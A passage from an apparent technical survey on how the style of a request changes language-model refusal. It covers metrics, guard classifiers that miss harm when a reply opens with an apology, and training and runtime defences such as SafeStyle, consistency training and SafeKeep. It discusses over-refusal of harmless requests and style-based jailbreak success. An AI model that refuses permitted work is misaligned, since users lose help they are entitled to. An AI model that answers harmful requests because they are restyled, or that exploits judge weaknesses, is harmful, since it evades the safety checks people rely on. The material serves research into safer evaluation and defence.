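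A good starting point is to pair a harmful request with a pseudo-harmful one that resembles it, such as XSTest's questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. FORTRESS, a safeguard test from Scale Labs, likewise pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one. The resemblance matters because almost any model can recognize an obviously harmless request. If the model never refuses the harmless requests, the test can't show whether a change of style reduces false refusals.

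The researcher then writes every request in a plain style and in each style under test. The plain version has to be a complete request, not a bare phrase. As controls, a paraphrase in the plain style shows how much any rewording matters, and neutral filler shows how much of the effect comes from added length.

Rewriting can also change what the request asks for, which may matter far more than style. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that rewriting 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for explanations removed the refusal in 263 cases. A check that only compared topics would have passed all of these rewrites. The checker should therefore also compare what a fully cooperative answer to each version would give the user, without seeing the models' replies. If one version fails, dropping that request in every style is safer because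 all styles then keep the same requests.

### Effects and flips

Let $H_s$ and $F_s$ be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses in style $s$, with $s=0$ for the plain style. The style effect on each set is

$$E_{\text{harmful}} = H_s - H_0, \qquad E_{\text{harmless}} = F_s - F_0$$

These are net changes. If refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 80%, the model may have started answering 15% of the requests. Or it may have started answering 20% and started refusing another 5%. The share of requests whose outcome flips separates these cases:

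$$\text{flips}_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[y_{i,s} \neq y_{i,0}\right]$$

$y_{i,s}$ is 1 if the model refuses request $i$ in style $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The share is 15% in one case and 25% in the other. Zhou and colleagues found many flips with little change in the averages, so a study needs to measure both.

A model can refuse a request on one run and comply on another, even when the wording stays the same. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, five times each. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs, but complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of the requests. A study that tries five styles once each, and counts a request as flipped if any style gets an answer, would therefore find some flips that style didn't cause. Repeating the plain wording five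 times gives a fairer baseline.

The interaction of style with harm is the difference between a style's effect on refusals of harmful requests and its effect on refusals of harmless ones. Percentage points are a poor scale for this comparison because a seven-point fall removes most of the refusals when the rate starts at 10% but only a small share when it starts at 95%.

### Threshold or discrimination?

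Signal detection theory provides a better scale. It assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence for refusing, that harmful requests give more on average, and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the sensitivity $d'$ as the distance between the two distributions of evidence, in units of their spread, and the criterion $c$ as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. Both follow from the refusal rates:

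$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better, and a higher $c$ means the model refuses less overall.

The table uses invented figures for one model.

| Style | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
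|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 95 | 10 | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| List | 80 | 3 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| Code | 60 | 10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Asking for a list and asking for code each raise the model's refusal threshold by about 0.7, but only asking for code makes the model much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model refuses fewer requests of both kinds when the user asks for a list, whereas with code it answers many more harmful requests and still refuses as many harmless ones as before.

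A study that reported only ASR would show rises of 15 percentage points for lists and 35 for code, but it would not show that lowering the threshold is a tolerable fix for lists and a bad one for code. If the developer lowered the threshold until the model again refused 95% of harmful requests, and $d'$ stayed the same, the model would also refuse about 14% of harmless requests for lists and about 54% of harmless requests for code.

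The change in $d'$ is also the interaction of style with harm, measured on the $z$ scale:

$$\Delta d' = \Delta z(H) - \Delta z(F), \qquad \Delta c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta z(H) + \Delta z(F)\big)$$

### What real models do

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, applied this method to a blank white image, which carries even less content than style does. They attached the image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, giving 22 settings. The table shows four of the results, with refusal rates before and after adding the image.

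| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Change in $d'$ | Change in $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 → 92.5 | 4.5 → 15.6 | +0.02 | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 | −0.34 | −0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | +0.01 | +0.85 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 | −0.75 | +0.29 |

The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. For Gemma and LLaVA, it changed almost nothing but the threshold, in opposite directions. Pixtral resembles the invented code example because it refused half as many harmful requests, while its refusals of harmless ones barely changed.

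Adding an image also makes the input longer, so Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of the image with that of filler text of the same length. In 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a useful comparison, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did, or in the opposite direction. In the other four, length could explain the effect.

System prompts also seem to affect refusal mainly by shifting the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities. The average threshold, $c$, was 0.30 when the prompt emphasised refusing and 0.55 when it emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompt in every model. The effects on discriminability, $d'$, were small and varied in direction. More detailed instructions lowered $c$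 from 0.51 to 0.36 without reliably changing $d'$.

Those results have some weaknesses. The three strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 requests. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same verdict as a human on just 68.6% of a sample of these models' replies. The analysis also counted clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all replies in the study, as non-refusals. A prompt that turned refusals into questions would therefore seem to make a model more permissive.

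### How far to trust d' and c

A change in $d'$ is harder to detect than a change in $c$, because $d'$ is the difference between two uncertain numbers and $c$ is half their sum, which gives $d'$ twice the standard error. With 200 requests in each set, the fall of 0.20 in $d'$ for lists in the invented example would have a standard error of about 0.28 if the two styles were independent samples. Comparing the same requests in both styles usually reduces the error, but a study of that size could still easily miss a real loss of discrimination, so finding no significant change in $d'$ is weak evidence that a style affects only the threshold.

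Adding requests usually narrows the margin of error more than adding repeats of each request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, for Claude Opus 5, going from one repeat to ten on 60 requests narrowed the margin from 12.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Going from 10 requests to 60, with ten repeats each, narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7. Researchers can calculate the margin with a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole requests, keeping all versions of a request together.

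Models that refuse everything cause another problem, because $z(100\%)$ is infinite. The usual correction, which *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) also uses, adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total:

$$H = \frac{\text{refusals} + 0.5}{n + 1}$$

The result then depends on the size of the test. A model that refuses all of 200 harmful requests gets a $z(H)$ of 2.81, and one that refuses all of 1,000 gets 3.29, even if the two behave identically. This is a practical concern with older test sets, and a Stanford catalogue of benchmarks lists both the XSTest prompts (Röttger et al.) and the HarmBench requests (Mazeika et al.) as saturated. To detect the effect of a style change on refusal in a strong model, researchers need harmful requests that the model sometimes answers.

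The formulas also assume that evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. If it doesn't, moving the threshold alone will change the calculated $d'$. Researchers can check this by running every style under several system prompts that encourage answering or refusing, which shift $c$ quite consistently, and plotting the refusal rate on harmful requests against the rate on harmless ones. If the points for lists fall on the same curve as the points for plain text, lists have changed only the threshold.

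Even then, $d'$ values from different test sets are not comparable, because $d'$ will be lower when harmful and harmless requests closely resemble each other than when they are easy to tell apart. $d'$ also measures only refusals, and a model may detect harm in requests it still answers.

### Judges that mistake an apology for safety

A judge can make more errors on replies in one style than in another. Many studies use guard models, classifiers that detect harmful requests or replies, and some guard models treat a refusal phrase as evidence of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a likely cause in two public training datasets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 are labelled "harmful". A guard model can therefore do well on this data by checking for an apology.

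To test for this, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies that each guard detected, and the percentage that it detected at first but missed after at least one of three added sentences. The control sentences were unrelated to refusal, for example "The capital of France is Paris."

| Guard | Detected at first | Missed after refusal sentence | Missed after control sentence |
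|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 67.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 75.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4 | 6.4 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2 | 6.0 | – |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, missed more than half of the harmful replies it had previously detected. The Nemotron guard was trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies, and a refusal sentence affected it only slightly more than a control sentence did. Smaller guards were generally worse than larger ones from the same family. The position of the refusal also mattered for some of them. On another test set, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 39.1% when the refusal came at the end.

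This error would distort a comparison between styles if one style produced more replies that refuse in words but help anyway. The guard would miss more of the harm in that style, making it look safer than it is. Models with tools often produce these mixed replies. However, the experiment used artificial sentences, so its rates don't show how often guards make this mistake on real replies.

The problem is at least partly fixable. Feng and colleagues disabled a few components in seven guard models, which reduced the average share of missed replies from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

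Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *RISA* (2026), for example, averages the verdicts of two guards, one from the Qwen3Guard family. Judges that score harm can also misjudge answers to harmless requests. *Silent Alarm* (2026) found that the StrongREJECT grader often marked sensible, useful answers to such requests as harmful. Calculating $d'$ therefore requires a judge that labels refusals and works the same way on the harmful and harmless sets.

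Researchers also need to decide how to count replies that judges disagree about. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, two judges labelled each reply, neither from the company behind the tested model. On requests from public test sets, they disagreed about 18.3% of replies to a request sent alone and 11.1% of replies later in a conversation. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the replies to requests sent alone, so the study counted them as non-compliance, then repeated the analysis under four other rules for handling them. A study of style could do the same, since a poem or a block of code may be harder to judge than plain prose.

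Many test sets give no information about how reliable their labels are. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious coding requests, and none reported a standard measure of agreement between judges on its refusal labels.

### Filters, token limits and late refusals

A refusal may come from the provider's filter instead of the model, as seemed to happen with Claude Fable 5 on medical questions. If a filter blocks a share $b$ of requests and the model refuses a share $r$ of those that reach it, the user sees a total refusal rate of

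$$R = b + (1-b)\,r$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a filter blocks 60% of harmful requests in plain text and 30% in list form, and that the model refuses half of the rest in both styles. The total share blocked or refused falls from 80% to 65%, although the model's own refusal rate hasn't changed. The drop comes from the filter, so training the model on lists would not address the cause.

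The total refusal rate, including requests blocked by the filter, shows what users experience, but studying the model itself requires counting those blocks separately. The filter may block different requests in different styles, so dropping the blocked requests from each style can leave two sets that don't match. It is better to compare only requests that reached the model in both styles, and to report the share blocked in each. The result may not hold for the blocked requests, though, because those that pass may be milder.

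A limit on the length of replies can also create false differences, as DeLeeuw's 80-token limit apparently did. In reasoning models, hidden reasoning can use up the limit. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when the limit was below 2,048 tokens, and that the same happened with GPT-5.6 sol below 1,024. If a judge labels these empty replies as refusals, a style that makes a model reason for longer would seem to make it refuse more. The study recorded replies as failed calls if they stopped at the limit with little text.

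An agent's final reply may not show what it did. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action before refusing. A study of tool schemas should therefore record both the model's actions and its final reply.

### Internal measures

Internal measures can help explain a style effect, but each captures a different part of it. A change in the average projection onto the refusal direction shows that a style has moved the activations towards or away from refusal. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation, so it can change even when the projection doesn't. AUROC doesn't change if a style shifts every projection by the same amount, even though the model may refuse far less when the projections are lower.

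AUROC is therefore closer to $d'$, and the average projection is closer to $c$. Under the assumptions of the signal detection model, the behavioural equivalent of AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the invented example, this gives 0.98 for plain text, 0.97 for lists and 0.86 for code. The figure for lists would hardly suggest that the model had begun to answer four times as many harmful requests.

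An internal measure that works well on plain text may also fail to track how a change in presentation affects refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured the refusal signal at the last token of the input in five models. In Kimi-VL, the signal separated refused from answered requests with an AUROC of 0.94 when there was no image. Adding the blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by 19.0 percentage points, but the signal predicted a fall of 2.1 points. It also failed to track the change in one version of LLaVA. In the other three models, the signal moved in the right direction. It accounted for 56% of the change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in the other LLaVA version, but predicted about twice the actual change in MiMo-VL.

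Intervening on the activations provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average change the image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last input token. When they added this change to 100 harmless requests without an image, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they removed it from the activations for the same requests with an image, refusals fell from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. The measured change therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect in this model.

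Researchers could also test the effect of style by changing the order of the prompt. A model of this kind processes its input from left to right, so text or an image that follows the request can't affect how the model processes the request itself. The blank image still changed refusal in most of the settings where it came after the request. If an instruction such as "answer as a list" has the same effect before and after the request, then it doesn't need to change how the model processes the request to have that effect. The instruction could still affect later processing, including the final decision.

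### What safety indices report

Public safety scores increasingly include false refusals, but their headline figures don't isolate the effect of style. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced a safety index that combines five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench. The index is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. One of the five evaluations tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. Even if some of these techniques change the style, the combined score can't be used to determine how much of a model's result is due to style, or whether the model's threshold for refusing or its ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests has changed.

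The index also tests different layers of protection in different models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects how someone could misuse each kind of model, as intended. But part of any gap between the two groups may come from filters in the developers' services, so the index doesn't reliably measure how well the models themselves learned to refuse.

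*RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology prompts, comes closer to separating discrimination from a general readiness to refuse. It uses Youden's $J$, which is the refusal rate on potentially dangerous prompts minus the rate on benign ones:

$$J = H - F$$

On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates for benign ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 had a $J$ of only 0.038 because it refused 94.6% of all prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, compared with 0.667 for Opus 4.6, because it refused more benign prompts.

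$J$ is easier to understand than $d'$, but it depends on the threshold. In the invented example, it falls from 0.85 in plain text to 0.77 for lists and 0.50 for code. If the list format had moved only the threshold, leaving $d'$ at 2.93, $J$ would still have fallen to 0.80, so more than half of the fall for lists comes from the threshold.

Other indices measure different things. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. That figure measures resistance to jailbreaks and includes no comparison with harmless requests. AILuminate tests chat models with single, artificial prompts. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the choice of prompts, errors by the judge and variation between replies to the same prompt as sources of substantial uncertainty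 in its results.

Among the established test sets, SORRY-Bench varies style most systematically, with 20 rewordings of each request. But all of its requests are unsafe, so it can measure a change in ASR but not in $d'$ or $c$. FORTRESS already has matched harmless prompts, but it would need each pair in several styles.

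## How can the effect of style on refusal be reduced?

Adding 50 refusals written in the style of the fine-tuning data is an easy way to stop small open models from losing their refusals in that style. Other remedies change the training objective or check requests and replies while the model is in use. Studies of these methods mostly measure how often models fail to refuse harmful requests, so it is often unclear whether a method makes a model better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse.

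### Refusals in the style of the data

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model can mix in some harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model keeps training on refusal. Xiao and colleagues found that writing these requests in the same style as the rest of the data helps. Their method, SafeStyle, adds 50 such requests with refusals to 10,000 ordinary examples. If the ordinary instructions all ask for poems, the harmful requests ask for poems too. When the data contains many styles, GPT-4o extracts the style wording and writes common word pairs from it into the 50 requests.

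The table gives the change in Llama-3.1-8B's ASR, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the training style. The ordinary safety examples came from the same source but kept their original wording.

| Defence | List | Poem | News | Legal | Shakespeare | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Ordinary safety examples | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
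| Limit on changes to first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| SafeStyle | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 | −34.0 | −8.4 |

Matching the style made almost no difference for lists but made a difference of about 18 points for poems and legal documents. Matching also added little when the training data were varied. After training on Dolly, Llama's ASR fell by 4.5 points with SafeStyle and 3.7 with ordinary safety examples. A company whose data come in many styles may get most of the benefit from 50 refusals in any style.

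Xiao and colleagues say that SafeStyle consistently outperforms five other defences, and it ranked first on ASR in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, though sometimes by a margin too small to matter. A method from Qi and colleagues limits how far training can change the first tokens of a reply. It kept Llama's ASR from rising by more than 0.6 points in any style, without any safety examples.

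The limit made Llama learn the new style less well. Xiao and colleagues measured this by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers. For poems, this rate rose by 12.2 points with the limit, 16.6 with SafeStyle and 16.8 with no defence. But for news, the limit did slightly better than SafeStyle. The limit's worst result was in Gemma-3-12B, where ASR for Shakespearean English rose by 26.7 points, compared with 16.0 with no defence.

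SafeStyle cut Llama's attack success rate for Shakespearean English by 34 points, so the 50 examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests it had previously answered. They may also have taught it to refuse harmless questions in that style. Llama did not start refusing everything in Shakespearean English, since its answers to ordinary requests in that style improved, but Xiao and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound harmful.

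A developer has to know the style in advance to use SafeStyle, so it matters whether the benefit transfers to other styles. Xiao and colleagues report that it does, but their averages include the style used in training. After training on legal documents, ASR averaged over six styles fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle and 0.9 with ordinary safety examples, but SafeStyle had a large advantage on legal documents themselves. If the figures come from the same runs, the average fall over the other five styles was about 0.1 points with SafeStyle and 3.0 with ordinary examples. The same calculation for the news runs gives 0.3 and 2.1. Ordinary, varied safety examples therefore seem at least as good for unseen styles, and a developer could easily use both kinds.

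### Harmless requests with the same wording

Changing the harmless examples in safety training data can reduce false refusals. These examples are usually general instructions that don't resemble the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 such instructions from Alpaca with 248 refusal triggers, which are harmless requests that GPT-4o had made from the harmful ones. They paired each trigger with a helpful answer. A phrase like "filing cabinet" then appears with both refusals and answers, so it no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

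They fine-tuned public variants of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that refuse very little. The table gives percentages of requests, first for three harmless sets and then for a harmful one.

| Test | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: Alpaca | Llama 3: triggers | Qwen2.5: before | Qwen2.5: Alpaca | Qwen2.5: triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala: refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 3.3 | 43.3 | 15.0 |
| GSM8K: refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
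| OR-Bench (hard): refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 10.4 | 99.6 | 51.6 |
| SORRY-Bench: answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 90.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

After training with Alpaca, the Llama variant refused OR-Bench's harmless prompts slightly more often than SORRY-Bench's harmful requests. After training with triggers, it refused 92% of the harmful requests but still refused 59% of the harmless prompts. A lower overall tendency to refuse would not have produced such a gap, so the model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Xue and colleagues write that their method reduced false refusals below the original level, but their results for these two models don't show this on any test.

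Using triggers also causes some additional missed refusals, and the increase was larger with reinforcement learning. In that setting, using triggers instead of Alpaca raised the Llama variant's ASR on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%, while false refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 98.5% to 57.1%.

The harmless requests also have to stay close to the harmful ones. With looser rewordings, the Llama variant refused 55% to 60% of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca. Developers would therefore need to make new triggers for each set of harmful requests, and the method may not help with alarming words missing from that set. Training on rationales alone, as Kim and Kim did, doesn't require this because it changes only the refusals.

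### Protecting more than the opening words

Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, so later training can easily overwrite it. Qi and colleagues tried to extend refusal beyond those opening words by training on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained this way. After 500 tokens of harmful text in its reply, the model refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary version. But 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from about 90% to 10%.

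Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protect particular words during fine-tuning instead. They compare how probable each token $v$ is in a chat model and its base version, averaged over positions $t$ in the chat model's replies to harmful requests $x$:

$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The 50 tokens with the highest scores include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma. Fine-tuning then minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for moving the probabilities of these tokens away from those in the original chat model.

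Most of the tests mixed harmful examples into the training data. With 10% harmful examples, training Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles raised its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 7.0% to 95.0%. Limiting how much training could change the first tokens kept ASR to 45.5%, and protecting the 50 tokens kept it to 13.5%. With no harmful examples, ordinary training raised ASR only to 8.0%. Protecting the 50 tokens lowered it to 6.0%, but news classification accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 90.9% for ordinary training.

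The title overstates how much the small set of tokens contributes. Penalizing every token gave an attack success rate of 73.0%, and restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered it only to 69.0%. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when Wang and colleagues also used the original model's predictions without the user's prompt, so that harmful text in the prompt had less influence on those predictions.

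Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, use a similar idea to add refusals to a finished chat model. They add the refusal direction to the model's activations, which produces a "teacher" that refuses everything. The unsteered "student" then replies to 100 harmful requests, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's, but only for a set $S$ of 50 tokens that the steering made more likely:

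$$L_t=\sum_{v\in S}p_{\text{student}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

The average attack success rate on seven sets of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3-8B. General ability barely changed in either model.

The tokens in $S$ depend on how much of each refusal the researchers examine. The first token alone gives openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", while seven tokens also give reasons such as "illegal" and "harmful". When they took the tokens from an unsteered Llama-3-8B's replies, $S$ consisted mostly of paragraph breaks. Training on it therefore affected layout instead of refusal, and raised ASR on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

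Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report a test of false refusals. This gap matters particularly for SafeSteer, because its teacher also refuses harmless requests. The trained models did only one or two percentage points worse on ordinary instructions, so they can't have refused many of those. But pseudo-harmful requests are a harder test.

### Training for the same decision

Consistency training targets dependence on style most directly, because it trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe two versions. In the output version, the model first writes a reply $y$ to the plain prompt $x_0$. It then learns to give the same reply to the altered prompt $x_s$:

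$$L_{\text{output}}=-\sum_t\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x_s,y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training and $\theta$ for the weights that training changes. The activation version ignores the reply and makes the model's activations on the two prompts alike:

$$L_{\text{activation}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_s)-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_0)\right\rVert^2$$

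The average covers all layers $\ell$ and the tokens $t$ that both prompts share at the end. This works when extra text comes before a question. If the style changes throughout the request, the prompts may share only the closing markers of the chat template, so the output version is better suited to style.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would help by giving Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model resisted the suggestion 49% of the time, and 86% of the time when they copied in its activations from the same question without the suggestion. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to match either its activations or its outputs on the plain prompt made it less sycophantic, and matching outputs did more to reduce jailbreaks. Because the model supplies its own training replies, developers can regenerate them whenever their policy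 changes. Training on replies from an older model reduced general knowledge.

The approach also works for personas. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 200 prompts that pushed Gemma-3-27B towards one harmful persona, then tested it with that persona and 43 others. The output version stopped the model from adopting any of them and preserved its good behaviour with benign ones. Transfer to other kinds of pressure was less reliable. Output training on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, but all three of the paper's activation-based methods made the model more erratic when a user repeatedly rejected its answers.

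These experiments used jailbreaks, stated opinions and other pressure on the model, so they don't show how well the method works for everyday styles such as lists or Shakespearean English. A developer who tried it on those styles would also need to change the training target, because a model trained to answer a request for a harmless poem in prose learns to ignore the request for a poem. For harmless requests, the replies to the plain and styled versions should match in whether they help, but each should follow its own format.

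Consistency training also copies the model's mistakes. If a model refuses a harmless question in plain wording, it will learn to refuse the question in every style. Its decisions would then depend less on style without being any more accurate. Gautam and colleagues cite a related warning that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misalignment. A developer should therefore correct the model's decisions on plain prompts before this training, or leave out the prompts that the model gets wrong.

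### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards replies that are both helpful and safe, so it doesn't require a fixed decision for each request. Yuan and colleagues explain that more severely unsafe answers receive larger penalties. A model that gives general information instead of a procedure can therefore score well however the user words the question.

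Yuan and colleagues report that this training made models safer on dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful purposes. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models became much more helpful because they gave partial answers instead of refusing outright. They found this both in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides this training.

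Rewarding a model for the content of its answers should in principle transfer to any style, but the judge that assigns the reward must be able to recognise harm in a poem, a program or another language. Some judges also treat an apology as a sign of safety. Training against a judge with such a weakness would teach the model to exploit it.

*ALTSTEER* also aims for more constructive replies, but it steers the model without changing which requests it refuses. This can make refusals more useful, but any effect of style on whether the model refuses will remain.

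### Putting the request in a familiar form

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show it the request in a form it handles well. SafeKeep, from *Tool Specifications Matter*, does this for agents, whose refusals weaken when the prompt describes tools in JSON. The model first reads the request with flat tool descriptions and answers whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it answers no, the usual agent runs with the JSON descriptions it needs. If it answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a stock refusal sentence, which the model then continues.

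On AgentHarm, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful tasks from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. A control that used the same two steps but kept the JSON during the safety check averaged 45.0%. The table breaks these results down and adds the percentage of harmless tasks that each model handled correctly. The figures for harmless tasks follow from the published overall accuracy, because the test has 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks.

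| Model | Harmful refused: no check | Harmful refused: JSON check | Harmful refused: SafeKeep | Harmless correct: no check | Harmless correct: JSON check | Harmless correct: SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 98 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 100 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 94 | 57 | 87 |

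SafeKeep's flat descriptions helped GPT-5.4-mini tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. The model refused more harmful tasks with the JSON check than with SafeKeep, but it also mishandled 43% of the harmless tasks with the JSON check, compared with 13% with SafeKeep.

SafeKeep still makes models mishandle some harmless tasks. If these errors were mostly false refusals, $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, rose from about 0.9 to 1.7 in Llama and 2.2 in Qwen. In GPT-5.4-mini, it was about 1.3 with or without SafeKeep. The method therefore seems to have made the two small models better at recognising harmful tasks, but GPT-5.4-mini mainly more cautious. It also requires an extra call to the model for each request.

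Bin Safi tried a similar remedy for respelled requests. The model first rewrites the request in its usual script, then responds to the rewritten version as a new request. The test covered five open models and three kinds of respelling, with 50 harmful requests for each combination. Refusal rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in the other three. Gemma-3-4B improved most, from refusing 34% of requests to 86% on Hindi in Latin letters. It refused 100% when given the correct Hindi text.

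The gain depended on how well the model decoded the text. Decoding was less accurate for Arabizi, which has no standard spelling, and three models gained only 6 to 10 percentage points on it. A decoding error could also remove the harmful word from the request, and the model then answered a harmless question. Specific harmful content appeared in at most 2% of the Arabizi replies. The experiment covered only harmful requests, so the method's effect on false refusals is unknown.

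The same idea might work for other styles. A model could restate a verse request in plain prose, use that restatement to decide whether to refuse, and then write the answer in the style the user wanted. But a restatement can lose meaning, and Bin Safi's results suggest that a poor restatement would lead to a poor decision.

### Checking the answer as it appears

A request's style can mislead a check that depends on the request's wording. Checking the answer instead avoids some of this risk. At regular intervals while the model is writing, the main method in *Any-Depth Alignment* reinserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This prompts the model to reconsider, and the model may then start to refuse. Without the marker, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused less than 25% of the time when its reply already contained 100 tokens of harmful text. With the marker, it refused over 95%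 of the time, even after 500 tokens.

A faster version uses a linear probe on the activations at the marker. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe stopped at least 99.7% of replies that already contained 500 harmful tokens. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still stopped over 99% of replies with 100 harmful tokens. Each check took only about 25 milliseconds. However, the developer needs access to the model's activations, and some harmful text may reach the user before a check.

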